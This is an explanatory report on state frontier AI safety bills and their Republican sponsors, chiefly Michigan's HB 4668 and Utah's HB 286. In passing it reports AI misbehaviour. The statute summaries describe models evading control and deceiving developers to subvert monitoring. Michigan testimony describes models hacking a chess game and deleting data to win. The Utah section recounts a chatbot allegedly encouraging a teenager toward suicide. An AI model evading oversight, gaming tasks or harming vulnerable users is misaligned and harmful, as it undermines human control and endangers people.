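# Republican sponsors and supporters of state frontier AI safety bills

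## What frontier AI safety bills require and how a legislator can support one

A frontier AI safety bill is a proposed law that puts duties on the companies training the most powerful AI models, to prevent mass casualties or very large damage. Congress has not passed one, and since 2024 state legislatures have considered their own. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws, all sponsored by Democrats. Republicans have written similar bills in Michigan, Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, and other Republicans voted for the Democratic ones. How much we can learn about a legislator from their support for a bill depends on what the bill requires and what sponsoring or voting for it involves.

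### Which models and which harms

In ordinary speech, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Legislators need a definition they can measure, so most of them use the amount of computing that went into training. The usual threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand chips, each performing a quadrillion operations a second, would take just under four months to reach it.

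California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the model for most later bills. The law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a frontier developer and has a few duties. Most of the duties apply only to a large frontier developer, which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

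Computing power is only a proxy for danger. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that a threshold set too broadly burdens relatively benign models. A count of training operations also doesn't measure what a model can do, so a company with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. California's legislators acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk, and they told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

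The harm has a narrow definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
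- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Falling share prices do not count as damage. Biased hiring software, faked campaign videos and a chatbot that harms one teenager are also far outside the definition.

### What a developer has to do under SB 53

The central duty is to have a safety plan, which the statute calls a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website and comply with it. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, how it responds when they have, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the plan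 at least once a year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

Under SB 53, a company sets its own risk thresholds, and the state can penalize it for breaking its own rules. The law does not fix an acceptable level of risk or require an official to approve a model before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) explains that developers hold most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their risk management and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. One weakness is that a company can satisfy the law with an undemanding plan. The main restraints are publicity and a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

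Besides the plan, a large frontier developer must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

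Frontier developers of any size must report a safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts even if no one is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The reports stay confidential, and the public gets an anonymized yearly summary.

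Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior, or punish them for doing so. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send a monthly update to each person who makes a report.

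SB 53 can fairly be read as a disclosure law with a modest fine. Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty for breaking its publication and reporting rules, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation. That is under 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier.

### The other bills, and how far they differ

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would also have covered companies that rent out computing power. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a shorter reporting deadline than SB 53 and a dedicated state office, but no whistleblower protection. Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly independent third-party audit.

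| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amendments March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
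| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Amendments brought New York's bill closer to California's law. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and its scope also depended on training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. She signed them on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, also requires large frontier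 developers to file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and to pay the cost of running the new office.

The audit is the largest addition since SB 53. The California and New York laws require a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but not to undergo an audit. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the engrossed version of SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, sees unredacted documents, and reports on whether the company has substantially complied. The company then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

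Lawyers and scholars disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes a coherent regime that looks deliberately coordinated. The second reading fits the frontier-model provisions better, because their definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk match almost word for word. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares these laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and with European rules, and finds that the most burdensome proposals failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Some on the right also support that lighter approach. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandated transparency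 the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

### Bills that belong to other categories

Most state AI bills do not address frontier safety. CSIS notes that states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years, on a wide range of topics. Republicans have sponsored far more bills on chatbots, deepfakes and liability than on frontier safety, and a legislator can support all of those while doubting that AI models will ever kill fifty people. A chatbot bill might require parental consent or a warning that the user is talking to a machine. Deepfake bills punish people who make or spread fabricated images, and liability bills determine whom an injured person can sue.

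Florida's "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" is a borderline case, but it falls outside the definition used here because it does not ask developers for a plan against catastrophic risk. The broad, Republican-backed package mostly addresses the concerns of consumers and parents, such as minors' use of companion chatbots. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposes both kinds of law, lists it as an "omnibus" package and puts the RAISE Act under frontier model safety.

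Some bills cover both frontier AI safety and child protection. Illinois representative Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would require one published plan addressing both subjects, with duties for frontier developers and large chatbot providers. Such bills count as frontier AI safety bills as long as amendments don't remove their frontier provisions.

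### Four degrees of support

The primary sponsor introduces a bill, finds votes for it, bargains over amendments and answers critics in committee. This work takes time and attracts opponents, so primary sponsorship is the best evidence of commitment in a legislative record. It does not prove that the sponsor wrote the bill. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, names the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. Sponsorship also does not prove that the legislator expected the bill to pass, since legislators sometimes introduce bills to start a debate.

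A legislator can cosponsor a bill just by adding their name, sometimes very late. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that Senator Cristina Castro joined SB 315 on May 30, 2026, a day after it cleared the legislature. Her cosponsorship shows she wanted to be associated with the bill, but it isn't evidence of who helped pass it. LegiScan bases its party labels on a bill's sponsors, not its votes. It labels the Illinois bill "Broadly Bipartisan". LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) labels the California bill "Partisan" and lists two Democratic sponsors, though some Republicans voted for it.

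A member who votes yes in committee advances the bill, but may only think the full chamber should decide or want to keep negotiating. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists senators' votes by name for one committee vote on SB 53, in which 13 voted yes, none voted no and two did not vote. The Senate floor vote in September was 29 to 8, with three absent. A missed vote is the hardest to interpret, because the member may have quietly opposed the bill or been held up elsewhere.

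A floor vote records each member's position on a particular version of a bill. The California Senate first passed SB 53 on May 28, 2025, but Wiener did not propose the new transparency duties for frontier developers until July. A senator's yes vote in May is therefore poor evidence of support for safety plans. The vote to count is the one on September 13, when the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments. To learn why legislators voted as they did, one has to look at their statements and allow for the audience they were addressing.

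### The federal setting

State legislators have worked under the threat of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In 2025 congressional Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the push for the moratorium in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

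A second attempt in Congress also failed, and President Donald Trump turned to an executive order. The text of Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, is in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so this one works indirectly:

- Under section 3, the attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
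- Under section 4, the secretary of commerce publishes a list of "onerous" state laws.
- Under section 5, states on that list lose eligibility for part of the remaining federal broadband money. Agencies also consider making other grants conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting law, or not enforcing one it has.
- Under section 8, two presidential advisers draft a recommendation for a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws.

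The child-safety exception appears only in section 8(b). Under it, the recommendation to Congress "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws relating to" child safety protections, most data center rules, or a state's own use of AI. Section 1 states a general aim of protecting children through the national framework, but sections 3, 4 and 5 have no exception for child-safety laws. Read strictly, the order leaves the administration free to sue over a child-safety law or withhold money because of one.

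The order does not name frontier safety laws. Section 4 comes closest, requiring the commerce secretary to list laws that may compel developers to disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. SB 53 relies mainly on compelled disclosure, through published safety plans and incident reports, so this clause is relevant to it but applies only if the compulsion is unconstitutional. The secretary can still list a constitutional law if it conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, which is a vaguer test. Section 5 also mentions laws not yet enacted, so a state with only a pending bill has some reason to worry about its grants.

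The White House released its legislative recommendations in March 2026. In November, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a Cato Institute commentary (Londono, 2026), still described a federal law as a future possibility that would have to survive a presidential veto.

The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* accuses states of pairing child-safety rules with frontier mandates to get around the order. The pairing offers little legal protection. At most, it shields a bill's child-safety rules, and only from a recommendation to Congress. It may help more politically, because the administration has promised to leave child safety to the states and will find such a bill awkward to attack.

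## Sarah Lightner's bill in Michigan

On June 24, 2025, a week before the US Senate dropped the moratorium on state AI laws, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner of Springport introduced House Bill 4668, a frontier AI safety bill, in the Michigan House. Lightner chaired the House Judiciary Committee. Her bill would in some respects require more of developers than the law California adopted that September. She introduced it alongside HB 4667, which would make using AI to commit a crime a separate felony.

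### Which developers the bill would reach

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) defines a large developer by the cost of its computing, whereas California uses training operations and revenue. A company must meet two tests. It must have developed a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose computing cost at least $5 million, and the computing for all the foundation models it developed in the preceding 12 months must have cost at least $100 million. Salaries and data don't count, and computing is priced at the going cloud rental rate. Five invented companies show how the tests work together.

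| Hypothetical developer | Computing cost of its largest model | Computing cost of all its models, past 12 months | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | $80 million | $140 million | Yes |
| Carmaker training one general-purpose model | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Firm training 30 small models | $4 million | $120 million | No |
| Start-up adapting another company's model | $200,000 | $200,000 | No |
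| Lab that trained a very large model two years ago | $150 million | $10 million | No |

The rule in the last row leaves a gap, because a company that stops training large models is no longer covered after a year, even if millions of people still use its older models.

The amount of computing needed to reach a dollar threshold also changes with prices. Suppose an hour on one advanced chip rents for $2. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 operations, on chips that each perform a quadrillion operations a second, takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs about $56 million. Two such runs in a year would make a company a large developer in Michigan. If the price fell to $1 an hour, it would take four runs. Michigan's bill has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded start-up with large training runs and no sales. Such a company would escape most of California's duties.

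### What a covered company would have to do

The bill defines "critical risk" much as California defines catastrophic risk. The damage threshold is the same $1 billion, but the threshold for deaths and serious injuries is more than 100 people, twice California's. Both laws' lists of causes include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and crimes by a model acting with little human intervention, but Michigan's does not list evasion of control as a separate cause. Harm inflicted by another person counts only if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely.

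Published accounts of the bill often get these numbers wrong. The nonpartisan House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Transparency Act* (2025), the official summary for legislators, puts the damage threshold at $1 million. A news article, *Michigan lawmaker introduces AI misuse and 'critical harm' measures in Lansing* (2025), puts it at $100 million. Both figures make the bill look much broader than it is.

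Each large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety plan, which the bill calls a safety and security protocol. The company would state the level at which it considers a risk intolerable and what it will do when a model passes that level. It would also explain how its tests account for the possibility that a model evades control, how it decides whether to release a risky model, and how it keeps intruders and its own staff from misusing one. As in California, the company would choose its own thresholds. It would also choose when and to whom to report a safety incident, a weaker requirement than the fixed deadlines in the California and New York laws.

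The reporting duties are heavier. Every 90 days the company would publish the conclusions of its recent risk assessments. If the risks had changed, it would also have to assess, for each type of critical risk, the model that would be most dangerous without safeguards, whether or not it had released that model. California also requires a summary of risks from internal use, but companies send it to a state office. Under Michigan's bill, the company would publish its report on its website, with redactions for trade secrets, public safety and national security.

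The bill would also require a yearly audit by a "reputable" outside firm. The auditor would look for breaches of the safety plan and for passages too vague to check. Checking for vagueness matters because a company that sets its own rules has a reason to word them loosely. The company would have to publish the findings within 90 days. Illinois enacted an audit requirement a year later, but Lightner's would have applied from January 1, 2026, two years before the Illinois one takes effect.

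The bill's whistleblower protections cover many people but are weak. They extend to contractors, corporate officers and even unpaid advisers who work on critical risks. A worker who suffers retaliation could sue for damages or reinstatement, but would have only 90 days to do so and would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they were about to make a protected report. In California, the company has to meet that standard of proof, at a later stage of the case. The maximum civil fine for violating the Michigan bill's whistleblower section would be $500.

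The attorney general could seek a court order and fines of up to $1 million per violation for breaches of the planning, reporting and audit rules. The attorney general could also ask a court to step in whenever a developer's activities presented an imminent critical risk, even if the company had followed its plan. This is the only provision that might stop a release directly. The fiscal agency could not estimate how much the fines would raise or how much the cases would cost the courts.

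### The companion bill and Lightner's reasons

The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4667* (2025) would set a mandatory eight-year sentence for anyone who possesses, develops, deploys or modifies an AI system intending to commit another crime with it. Anyone who develops, deploys or modifies such a system and then uses it in a crime would also face eight years. Supplying a system for someone else's crime would carry four years. Judges could not suspend these terms, and offenders would serve them without parole, on top of the sentence for the other crime. The House Fiscal Agency's *Artificial Intelligence Felonies* (2025) gives an average cost of $46,200 a year per prisoner, so one eight-year term would cost the state about $370,000.

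Nearly all of Lightner's reported remarks are about this second bill, HB 4667. She gave the example of a caller who clones someone's voice to cheat that person's grandmother. Without a specific offense, she told the Michigan Advance, "we leave our most vulnerable residents, like a grandma, in legal limbo." In FOX 47 News' *Michigan lawmakers propose felony charges for AI-assisted crimes*, she objected that prosecutors can charge the fraud while the tool that made it convincing "disappears in the eyes of the law." She told her committee that the bill would treat AI as "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty." It works much like Michigan's existing law that adds a penalty for carrying a gun during a felony.

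These remarks suggest that Lightner approached AI as a crime and public safety issue, and saw it as a dangerous tool in human hands. HB 4668 partly reflects that view, since the harms it lists include weapons and cyberattacks. But it also covers a model that acts with little human intervention, a danger that the comparison with a gun leaves out. Lightner has said little on record about that danger or about why she wanted safety plans and audits, so her reasons for the frontier bill must mostly be inferred. The bill's text has much in common with New York's RAISE Act, which had passed that state's legislature earlier in the month.

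### The hearings

*What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*, from the Lansing news service MIRS, reports that two outside witnesses argued for HB 4668 at the committee's first hearing, almost certainly on June 25, 2025. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project, one of the groups behind California's SB 53, testified that AI "increasingly behaves in ways that its creators struggle to control" and that many experts expected a much scarier position within a year. Daniel Kroth, a Michigan native at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, described models that hacked into a chess game's software and deleted information to win when they were losing to a human. He called that almost funny, but said it would be much less so in a hospital or an industrial control system.

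Members mostly asked practical questions. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be legally responsible if a system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth answered that the developer could be. Neither of Lightner's bills clearly establishes that liability. HB 4668 penalizes failures of planning, disclosure and auditing but creates no liability for the harm itself, and HB 4667 targets people who intentionally use or supply AI for crime. Kroth may have had existing law in mind. Another Republican, Brian BeGole, asked who would police the companies, and Doris pointed to the attorney general.

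Kelly Breen, a Democrat from Novi, asked the sharpest questions. She objected that HB 4667 would attach eight years in prison to any crime, and gave the example of a Bart Simpson-style prank call to a bar. Lightner replied, "This is a starting point." Breen also asked about conflict with federal law, given the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation. Doris said his side would "definitely support the same bill at the federal level" but that Congress was slow and the risks were already here. That is a reason for a state to act first, but it doesn't settle what would happen to the state's law if Congress or the courts objected.

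Business opposition had organized by the committee's second meeting on the bill, on September 10. The Michigan Chamber of Commerce's *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) called HB 4668 well-intentioned but overly burdensome, and asked for federal legislation instead of differing state rules. The Chamber also feared legal uncertainty for businesses using open-source tools in good faith. The bill's duties apply to developers above the spending thresholds, so a business that merely uses such a tool would have none. But a company that released a large model openly would have to account for the ways others might modify it.

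### The Mackinac Center's objection

The Mackinac Center, a free-market research institute in Michigan, attacked Lightner's two bills more harshly from the right. It predicted that they would drive AI development out of the state, "likely to China or other Asian economies." It also likened them to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had repealed in his first week back in office, and warned of a "Lansing Effect" comparable to California's influence on technology rules.

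Much of the argument depends on HB 4667's definition of AI, which covers "any machine-based system that can process data." The institute reasoned that sorting customers in a spreadsheet would qualify, so a shop owner prosecuted for a minor offense could face eight extra years. It did not mention that the bill excludes "AI-adjacent technologies," including software that cannot act independently of its user. A defense lawyer would cite that exclusion, but its wording is muddled and a prosecutor could contest it. The shop owner would also need to have used the spreadsheet to further the crime. Even so, the institute and Breen, on opposite sides, were both right that the bill sets no minimum level of seriousness for the underlying offense.

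None of this applies to HB 4668, which would impose no duty on a small firm unless it spent $100 million on computing within a year. The prediction of an exodus is also doubtful because the bill's definition of a large developer does not mention location. A company that moved from Lansing to Ohio or Shenzhen would face the same two tests, although Michigan might struggle to enforce its law against a firm with no business in the state. Michigan also has little frontier training to lose, since the best-known American frontier developers are in California.

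The institute also expected class actions over breaches of HB 4668, but the attorney general would enforce the bill, and only employees who suffer retaliation could bring private suits. The institute's complaint that the bills punish what is already illegal is right about HB 4667, since fraud is already illegal with or without a cloned voice, but wrong about HB 4668, because no Michigan law requires a developer to publish a safety plan.

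A narrower version of the objection still holds. Quarterly public reports and a yearly audit cost money, and a company facing slightly different rules in every state might keep a product or an office out of the strictest one. When supporters said at the hearing that they would welcome the same rules from Congress, they in effect conceded that a single national law would be better. The extra burden has shrunk since 2025, because the largest developers now have to publish safety plans in California and will have to be audited in Illinois.

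### Ten votes and no floor vote

Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025) described the measure in July as having support from both parties. Lightner was its only sponsor at the time, and MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025) lists no cosponsor.

On September 10 the Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 0 to report HB 4668, with six Republicans and four Democrats, including Breen, in favor. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for the next day shows that the members recommended sending the bill to the Committee on Communications and Technology, although some legislative trackers record the vote as approval. For another bill reported at the same time, the members recommended that it pass. The vote on HB 4668 therefore shows that nobody on the committee wanted to kill the bill, but it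 is weak evidence that all ten would have voted for it on the floor.

The bill stayed in its new committee, Communications and Technology, for a week. On September 18, the Republican floor leader, Bryan Posthumus, had 13 bills moved from that committee to several others, according to the Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025). HB 4668 went to Regulatory Reform. It returned to Communications and Technology on March 19, 2026, as LegiList's *HB 4668* shows. LegiPlex's *Michigan House Bill HB4538* shows another of the 13 making the same move back that day, so the moves look like housekeeping and are probably not evidence of how House leaders viewed Lightner's bill.

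In late June 2026, LegiPlex's *Michigan 2025-2026 Regular Session All Bills* still listed the March referral as the frontier bill's last action, and no floor vote had come to light by December. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session closes at the end of the month. HB 4667, the crime bill Lightner had explained to reporters, made less progress than the frontier bill, which got out of committee though she had said little about it publicly. MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4667* (2025) shows no action after its referral to Judiciary, the committee she chaired.

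## Doug Fiefia's bill in Utah and the White House memo

Utah's frontier AI safety bill got further than Lightner's in Michigan. Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Herriman, introduced House Bill 286 in January 2026. A committee backed it without dissent, and it reached the House floor within three weeks, but it never got a floor vote. On February 12 the White House sent the Utah Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable," and most accounts attribute the bill's failure to the memo. But the House had put the bill on hold a week earlier, so the memo can't fully explain the failure.

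### A former Google salesman

Fiefia, the son of Tongan immigrants, grew up in Utah and moved to Silicon Valley to work in sales at Google. He rose to manage a team that helped other companies adopt an early Google AI model, and what he saw disturbed him. In the Associated Press profile *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI*, Riccardi (2026) quotes him as concluding that the big technology companies "were worried about making money, not doing right for the human race." He still works in the industry, at a Utah cloud computing and AI company. Since January 2025 he has represented a House district that includes Herriman, Riverton and South Jordan, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

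Fiefia had opposed federal efforts to restrict state AI laws before he introduced HB 286. In June 2025 he wrote to Utah's US senators asking them to take the moratorium on state AI laws out of the federal budget bill. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that House Republican leaders joined the letter. KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation* reported that Fiefia called Trump's executive order overreach when Trump signed it that December.

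Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead an AI task force at the Future Caucus, a network of younger state lawmakers. Alex Bores, the Democrat who wrote New York's RAISE Act, is also a member. Priestley told Riccardi that members share ideas for bills and advice on handling lobbyists.

### What HB 286 would have required

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version the committee adopted, closely follows California's SB 53. It uses the same thresholds for computing power, revenue and catastrophic harm, but exempts universities that build frontier models purely for academic research.

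The bill's "public safety plan" covers much the same ten subjects as California's. The bill also closely copies California's duties to publish risk assessments with each new model and to report regularly on internal use. The reports go to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

In most of the places where the two texts differ, Utah's is stricter.

| | California SB 53 | Utah HB 286 |
|---|---|---|
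| Child protection plan | No | Yes |
| Who must report safety incidents | Frontier developers of any size | Large frontier developers only |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable after a death or injury | Always reportable |
| Loss of control over a model | Reportable after a death or injury | Also reportable if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Employees with whistleblower protection | Those who assess or manage the risk of incidents | All |
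| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The child protection plan was the main addition. It would have applied to large frontier developers that run a chatbot with at least a million monthly users, if minors are likely to use it. Each developer would have had to explain how it assesses and reduces the risk that the chatbot will act toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury (including self-harm) or severe emotional distress.

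This test applies a standard for human conduct to software, and companies would have found it awkward to use. After learning of a disturbing conversation, staff would have had to decide whether a person who wrote the same messages would have been reckless, and if so report it to the state within 15 days. The duty also had an obvious gap, because it did not cover firms that run companion chatbots on another company's model and train no frontier model themselves.

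The whistleblower section was much more generous to employees than Michigan's. Any employee of a frontier developer could have reported a specific and substantial threat to public safety or to a minor, to the state in writing or through the company's internal process. An employee who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs within four years of the retaliation and within two years of learning the relevant facts. The employee would have had to show only that retaliation was more likely than not, a lower standard of proof than in Lightner's bill. A court could also have made an employee pay the company's legal fees for a suit with no reasonable basis.

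The version Fiefia introduced, which the Utah Legislature printed on January 19, had the same thresholds, duties and penalties as the substitute. The substitute named Senator Michael McKell, a Republican from Spanish Fork, as the Senate sponsor. It also would have sent the fines to a restricted account instead of the state's General Fund. With the legislature's approval, the attorney general could have spent that money on enforcement, including outside experts on AI safety.

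The bill would have cost the state little. The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note H.B. 286* (2026) put the ongoing cost of the introduced version at $208,000 a year, and the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286 (Buff)* (2026) put the substitute's at $105,000. The second note also listed $1 million a year in revenue for the new account, which equals the maximum fine for one first violation.

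### The case Fiefia made

Fiefia presented the bill on January 27 to the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Committee, of which he is a member. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list two people who helped him, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project. The project had also backed SB 53 and Lightner's bill. Seven of the ten members of the public who then spoke supported the bill. Most of the seven came from groups concerned with children and technology, such as Utah Parents United and Smartphone Free Childhood US.

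*Bill seeks greater accountability from large AI companies on child safety* (Ginos, 2026) gives the fullest report of what Fiefia told the committee. He began with Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Adam first asked for help with homework and later wrote about depression and thoughts of self-harm. Fiefia said the chatbot discouraged Adam from seeking help from other people and offered to draft a suicide note. He blamed Adam's death on OpenAI, which he said had rushed out a new model to keep up with a competitor.

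Fiefia told the story again on the House floor, adding that the company had released the chatbot two weeks early. "They didn't follow their own safety protocols," he said, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. The accusation ties the death to the bill, which would have let the state fine a company for breaking its own published plan. But he presented a contested account as fact. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) attributes the details of the conversations to a lawsuit that Adam's family brought against OpenAI.

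HB 286 would have dealt with only part of what he described. Before putting a new model into ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had to publish a summary of its child-safety assessments and their results, which would have made a skimpy assessment easier to spot. The company could still have released the model early if its plan allowed that. The bill's 24-hour rule for alerting the police or another public safety agency would have covered only incidents connected with catastrophic risk or a frontier model's security. A chatbot encouraging one teenager toward suicide would have fallen under the 15-day rule, and one of the exchanges Fiefia read to the committee took place five days before Adam died.

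Fiefia kept the rest of his case modest. He wanted companies to say how they would keep children and the public safe, and "then if there's an incident, you report it" (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*). In his press release, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, he pointed out that most AI companies had already voluntarily promised to write safety plans. On that view, the bill would mainly hold them to those promises. He told the committee he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety protocol standards. The January 19 text has no audit requirement, so he must have dropped the audit before introducing the bill.

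He also said the bill had "no content mandates, no government pre-approval, no micromanaging algorithms." That is accurate, since no provision tells a company how to train a model or what it may say. But he went too far when he added that the bill "doesn't touch development" and therefore doesn't stifle innovation. A company's public safety plan has to cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of models it uses only internally, and the company has to do what the plan promises. Those duties begin well before a product reaches a customer in Utah, and Republican leaders later objected to the bill on roughly this ground.

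At the hearing, Gordon-Levitt told the committee that the federal government hadn't done anything yet, "but thank goodness the states are stepping up." Fiefia made a related argument about states' rights that spring, when Republican activists at a backyard meeting asked him about defying Trump. He answered that standing up for the states mattered most when a fellow Republican was president, because it showed that the principle was sincere. He agreed with much of what Trump said on taxes but disagreed with him on AI.

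The Abundance Institute, a Utah organization, and TechNet, a network of technology executives, spoke against the bill on January 27. The Abundance Institute's chief executive later argued that parents should be the ones to police their children's use of AI. Andrew Wood, TechNet's regional director, said the bill went "well beyond" California and New York by adding requirements and accelerating timelines. The bill did add requirements, but its 15-day deadline for reporting an incident matched California's and was longer than New York's 72 hours. Wood may have been thinking of the start date, May 6, 2026, only two months after the session would end.

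Wood also objected to putting child safety and frontier safety in one bill. The bill gives each its own plan, definition of risk and type of incident, so a company could comply with either half separately. But combining them gave anyone who disliked the frontier half a reason to stop both.

The committee voted 8 to 0 to recommend the substitute, with two members absent. Doug Owens, a Democrat, made the motion, and Fiefia voted in favor. A poll commissioned by two advocacy groups showed more than 90 percent support for every part of the bill, according to Deseret News (2026).

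### From the committee to the memo

PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) reproduces the legislature's dated list of actions on the bill. The list and the memo together give this sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 20 | The House receives HB 286 |
| January 27 | The committee recommends the substitute, 8 to 0 |
| February 5 | The bill comes up on the floor, and the House "circles" it |
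| February 12 | The White House sends its memo |
| March 3 | The House moves the bill from its calendar to the Rules Committee |
| March 6 | The House files it with the bills that did not pass, and the session ends |

On February 5, the Utah House circled HB 286 on a motion by Casey Snider, the Republican majority leader. Circling a bill postpones debate but keeps the bill's place on the calendar. A circled bill can come back at any time, and many do.

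The White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which handles relations with state and local governments, wrote in its memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda." The memo gave no legal argument, identified no offending provision and proposed no amendment. Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate who had testified for the bill, blamed David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. Sacks had criticized California's similar law, but the memo names only the office.

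Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story, reported that the memo was addressed to Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader of the Utah Senate. White House officials had also spoken with Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, urging him not to move the bill. One unnamed source said an official told Fiefia that nothing he could do would satisfy the administration. Only that source supports the account, but it is consistent with the memo's use of the word "unfixable."

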